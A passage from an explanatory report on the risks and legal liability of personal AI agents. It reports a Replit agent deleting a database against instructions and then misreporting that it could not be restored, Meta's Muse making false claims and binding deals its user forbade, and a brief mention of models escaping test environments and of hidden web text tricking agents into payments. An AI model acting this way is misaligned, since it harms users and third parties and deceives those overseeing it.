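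Some of the damaged gene lists can't be repaired without the original. In 166 of the 987 damaged files that Ziemann and colleagues found, nothing else in the file could be used to work out the right name. The genes MARC1 and MARCH1, for example, both turn into March 1, so nobody can tell from the date which one it was. If the agent fills in Ana's sheet badly, she can have it filled in again from her folder of PDFs, as long as the agent is allowed to add files to the folder but not to change or delete them.

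An agent can also be wrong about whether an action can be undone. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. The agent deleted the app's database despite instructions not to change anything. It then told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Someone who had believed the agent might have lost the data for good.

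### Drafts, delays and backups

The safest way to handle an irreversible action is to put a reversible step before it, such as writing a draft before sending an email. If the agent only writes drafts, Ana can read a reminder to a supplier at nine o'clock, correct the amount and send it herself. The agent's software should block sending, because a Gmail access token that allows the agent to create drafts also allows it to send them.

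Delayed sending takes less of the user's time but works only if the delay is long enough. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds, which helps someone who has just noticed a typo but not someone who is asleep when the agent sends it. If the agent schedules a message for noon, Ana has the whole morning to cancel it.

The equivalent for files is a backup, a separate copy made before the mistake. A folder that syncs between a laptop and the cloud isn't enough, because deleting a file in one place deletes it in the other. Many such services keep deleted files and earlier versions for a limited time, often 30 days. If the agent starts to misread the print shop's dates in March and Ana notices in June, every version the service still has from the past 30 days contains the errors.

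Restoring an old version also removes any correct changes made since. If Ana restores the sheet from March, she loses three months of good rows along with the bad ones. If the sheet has one column for the date of the run and another for the name of the saved PDF, she can instead filter for the print shop's invoices since March and correct only those.

Bookkeepers have long corrected a wrong entry by adding a second one that cancels it, rather than erasing the first, so the history remains visible. If Ana's agent may add rows but not change old ones, it can't quietly damage the records of past months, and she can trace every correction.

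*GoEX* (Shishir Patil and colleagues, 2024) proposes building this into the software that runs agents. The agent would act first and let the person judge the result, provided that the software could undo the action or limit the possible damage. This suits Ana's spreadsheet, because a finished row is easier to judge than a request for permission to add one. It doesn't suit email, because no software can take back a message once the agent has sent it. If the agent sends the print shop a rude demand for a refund that Ana isn't owed, she can only write again and apologize.

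## Harm to other people and legal responsibility

If Ana's agent sends the print shop a rude demand for a refund, somebody there who never chose to use an agent has to read it, check the accounts and write back. A script can bother outsiders too, for example by emailing 400 customers the same reminder, but it sends only what its author wrote. An agent writes a new message to each person, which can include a promise.

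### People who never chose the agent

Usman, the buyer in the Marketplace case, spent an evening driving his family to meet a seller who didn't know about him. Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that he later received a message from the seller's account with an apology and a suggestion to meet another day. He had little reason to believe it after the first trip.

An agent can also affect people without writing to them. In its launch announcement, Meta suggests that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions when it sends party invitations. A diet can reveal an illness or a religion, and the friends gave that information to their host rather than to Meta. The EU's data protection law exempts a private person's party planning, but not the company whose software processes the guest list. The law would also apply to Ana if she were in the EU, because she runs a business.

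Agents harm businesses when they act for a user without accounting for the effects on those businesses. If an agent reserves tables at three restaurants while its user decides, two of them may turn away other guests to hold tables that go unused.

Ana's setup avoids most of this because her agent writes only to her. The main risk to others is a missed invoice, which would delay payment to a supplier. The supplier may be entitled to interest whether Ana, a script or an agent overlooked the bill.

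### Whether an agent should identify itself

If Usman had known that software was answering him, he could have asked to hear from the owner before he set out. Meta promises that Muse checks with its user before it sends an email, but makes no promise to the person who receives it. Cue's agents write from their own addresses, which helps a little, although an unfamiliar address doesn't show that software wrote the message.

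Since 2019, California law has forbidden using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale. Robb wanted help with his messages and didn't set out to deceive anyone, so he probably wouldn't have broken the law even if he lived there.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires developers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The rule applies even if nobody intends to deceive. It would seem to cover replies that Muse writes and sends by itself, but probably not an email that Ana reads, corrects and sends, because the recipient is then dealing with Ana.

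There are good reasons not to disclose the use of AI in drafts that the user has read. A label on every message with some AI in it would soon mean nothing, and sellers may fear that buyers will bargain harder with software than with a person. These reasons are much weaker when the agent can make a commitment before its user has seen the conversation, because the other person is then relying on a decision that no human has made. One sentence would be enough: "I'm Matt's AI assistant, and he will confirm the price and time himself."

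### Who has to honor the agent's agreements

When an agent accepts an offer, its user is usually legally bound by the resulting contract. In the United States, the main rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. This definition covers both a cron job that orders printer paper and the AI agent Muse.

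Section 14 of the act lets such a program form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody on its user's side knew about the deal. Under this rule, Robb couldn't get out of the keyboard sale just because he never saw Usman's offer.

Section 10 covers a person's error in dealing with somebody else's program. Suppose Usman had meant to offer $10 but typed $100, and Muse accepted without giving him a chance to correct the error. He could cancel if he told Robb promptly, gave back the keyboard and hadn't benefited from it. The section gives Robb no matching right, because Muse is his own program.

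Robb would have to rely on the general law of mistake to undo an error by his own agent. A seller can usually back out only if the buyer knew or should have known about the mistake, or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. An offer of $10 for a used keyboard listed at $15 looks like ordinary haggling, but if Muse had accepted $10 for a $1,500 laptop, the buyer should have suspected a mistake.

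The American act doesn't apply in Toronto, but Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act has similar rules on both points, so Robb was probably obliged to sell Usman a keyboard for $10. Muse also suggested to another buyer that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum, but Robb could still refuse that offer because a hint about price is normally not an acceptance.

The 1999 act treats a program as a tool, and people are generally responsible for what their tools do. Its official comments also anticipated that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the law. The strongest case for adapting it would be a seller whose agent ignored the instruction "never below $15". But the buyer can't see that instruction, and if the seller could cancel the sale, nobody could safely rely on a message from an account that an agent might be running. It would be fairer to let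 the sale stand and ask whether the agent's maker should compensate the seller.

### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The bot replied that passengers could buy a ticket right away and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline didn't accept claims after the trip. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, noting that the airline was treating the bot as a separate legal entity, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

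The case concerned a false statement that somebody relied on, so it supports Usman's complaint about "Yep, I'm here!" more than any complaint about the price. But it is a weak precedent for him, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. A court might also expect less care from Robb, a private seller using a bot that Meta had built, than from Air Canada, a company answering customers through a bot on its own website.

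A lawsuit would hardly be worth it anyway, since Usman's provable losses were some fuel and perhaps the extra $5 another keyboard would cost. The negative rating he gave Robb took a minute and probably had more effect than a lawsuit would.

### Purchases the user didn't want

Suppose Ana's agent orders 100 boxes of printer paper instead of 10. Section 10 would be little help to her, because her agent made the error and most shops let buyers correct an order before paying.

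US rules on unauthorized payments probably wouldn't cover Ana's purchase. They limit a customer's loss to $50 if a thief uses their credit card, or if a thief uses their debit card and they report it within two business days of learning about the loss. But the rules apply only if the payment was made without the customer's authority and brought the customer no benefit. The debit card rules also cover only personal accounts, and they exclude payments by anyone to whom the customer gave the card, until the customer tells the bank to stop them. Ana gave her agent a way to pay and asked it to buy paper, so her bank would probably tell her to take the matter up with the shop.

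The law is less clear when hidden text on a web page makes an agent pay a criminal. The user authorized the agent to spend money, but not to give it to a thief. Banks generally have to refund customers when a thief gets their card details by trickery. But here the thief tricked the agent and may never have had the card details. Courts do not appear to have settled whether the refund rule applies.

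Private guarantees fill part of the gap. According to Meta, purchases that Muse pays for through Link come with free returns and protection against loss, damage and later price drops. If the paper qualifies, Ana can send 90 boxes back. The protection covers only the user's purchases, so it doesn't help someone who sells too cheaply or a stranger who makes a wasted trip.

Providers' terms leave much of the remaining risk with the user. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the past 12 months. For a customer who had paid for a year of ChatGPT Plus, the limit was $240, as much as a single bill from Ana's print shop. The terms also required business users to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued over their use of the service. Consumer law overrides some such clauses, especially in Europe.

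### Amazon's dispute with shopping agents

Amazon has gone further than most websites to keep agents out. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, alleging that the company disguised the agent in its Comet browser as a human shopper. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competitor that undermines Amazon's advertising. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

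The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, canceled that order on August 4. The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser, while its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Since Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the judges concluded that the shopper accesses the site and the agent is a tool. Amazon tried again, but on September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

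The judges kept the ruling narrow, stating that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions under other laws, and noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the hacking law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. But in comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that if shoppers are the ones who access the site, as the ruling suggests, Amazon might take legal action against them.

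Amazon now relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violates the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Those conditions are a contract with the shopper, so the person who sent Muse to buy a stroller is the one who may have broken it. On September 21, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity, accusing the company of misleading the appeals court. That lawsuit is still undecided.

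Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains why Amazon relied on its terms. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but the file has to list them by name, and Muse doesn't give one. Manic also thinks Amazon can't use the hacking law after the August ruling. That conclusion may be premature for Muse, because its browser runs in Meta's cloud, not on the shopper's computer. Meta's machines do contact Amazon's, so a court would have to decide the question on different facts.

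Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which are expected to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and that agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages. The comparison has some merit, since a site has to handle the complaints and returns from an agent's mistakes. But a delivery app is a separate business between the restaurant and the customer, whereas an agent can also be seen as the customer's way of using a browser. Amazon also has a commercial interest. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes Amazon's block on Muse as part of an industry fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

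### Laws that would make developers pay

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems and cloud software. Anyone harmed by a defect, whether or not they are a customer, can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms. If a defective agent deleted a photo album that its user shared with a friend, the friend could claim the cost of restoring the pictures.

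The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, so nobody could claim under it for a keyboard sold too cheaply, a wasted drive or a leaked address. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, such as Ana's spreadsheet. Free open-source software developed outside a business is excluded too, so many OpenClaw users could have no manufacturer to sue.

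A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that an AI company's negligence had caused a loss, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with agents have led to new calls for such a law.

In the United States, the most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, released it as a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

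A rule like this might help Usman because he is a third party, but Robb, as the user, would still depend on Meta's terms. Much would depend on how "unintended" is interpreted. Nobody meant Muse to claim that Robb was at home, but Meta could argue that Robb authorized sending the address by choosing "Allow Always". The sponsors seem to have had larger harms in mind. Jacobs mentions models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

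Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is closer to Usman's problem. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm that agents cause. Some senators from both parties want users as well as makers to face civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

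The best argument for making developers pay is that they can correct a fault for millions of people at once, while a user can't even inspect it. But developers don't control what users ask for, and a company that had to pay for every bad bargain might make its agent ask for approval too often to be useful. A reasonable compromise would hold users responsible for actions they clearly authorized, and developers responsible for anything the agent made up or did against an explicit instruction. Telling these apart would require an audit trail kept by ordinary software.

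### Work accounts and OpenClaw bans

An employer can be held responsible for what a bot tells a customer, as Air Canada was, even if the employer never chose to use the bot. If a sales representative connects a work mailbox to a personal agent and the agent promises a customer 20% off, the customer has good reason to think the company made the offer. The agent's provider also receives the customer's emails, which the employer may have promised to keep confidential.

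Several organizations have responded with bans. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Some of these employers told staff who had already installed it to report this so that the software could be checked and possibly removed. A month earlier, a Meta executive told Wired about warning a team that they could lose their jobs if they didn't keep OpenClaw off their work laptops.

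A company ban on personal agents is hard to enforce, because an employee can forward work email to an agent on a private phone. It also takes away a useful tool from people who may have no other way to automate their work. Companies faced the same choice with spreadsheets, and most decided to supervise their use instead of banning them.

### Office controls that are missing at home

Banks have particular reason to supervise employees' spreadsheets. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office. The bank's investigation found that staff had run a new risk model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The error made the trades look less risky than they were, though it didn't cause them.

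Large companies commonly keep an inventory of the spreadsheets and small databases that employees have built, and rank them by how much damage an error could do. A file used to prepare the annual accounts gets an owner, a reviewer and a record of changes, while a lunch schedule gets no further attention. Most of these controls would also suit personal agents, but some, such as review by a second person, require colleagues, whom someone using an agent on their own may not have.

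| Control | In a company | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | staff register important files, and software searches shared drives for others | a list of automations and the accounts each one can use |
| Ranking | managers estimate what an error in each file would cost | the same, in a few minutes |
| Independent review | someone other than the author checks the formulas | none, unless a friend or accountant agrees to help |
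| Separation of duties | one person enters a bill and another approves the payment | none for someone who lives or works alone |
| Change control | a new version goes into use only after testing | possible for the user's own instruction, but the provider can change the model at any time |
| Deputy | a colleague can take over if the owner is away | usually none |

The inventory is the easiest to copy and probably the most neglected. People forget about an agent they tried once, and it may still have access to their mailbox a year later. With a list, Ana could go through her automations twice a year and disconnect the ones she no longer uses.

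The most serious gap is the lack of independent review. A colleague who checks a spreadsheet doesn't share all the author's assumptions and may ask why a credit note appears as a bill. Ana wrote the instruction, reads the morning message and pays the invoices, so a misunderstanding at the start can go unnoticed at every stage. If an accountant already looks at her books each quarter, Ana could ask the accountant to compare ten supplier emails with the rows in her sheet. A person using an agent for household bills rarely has anyone to ask for such a check.
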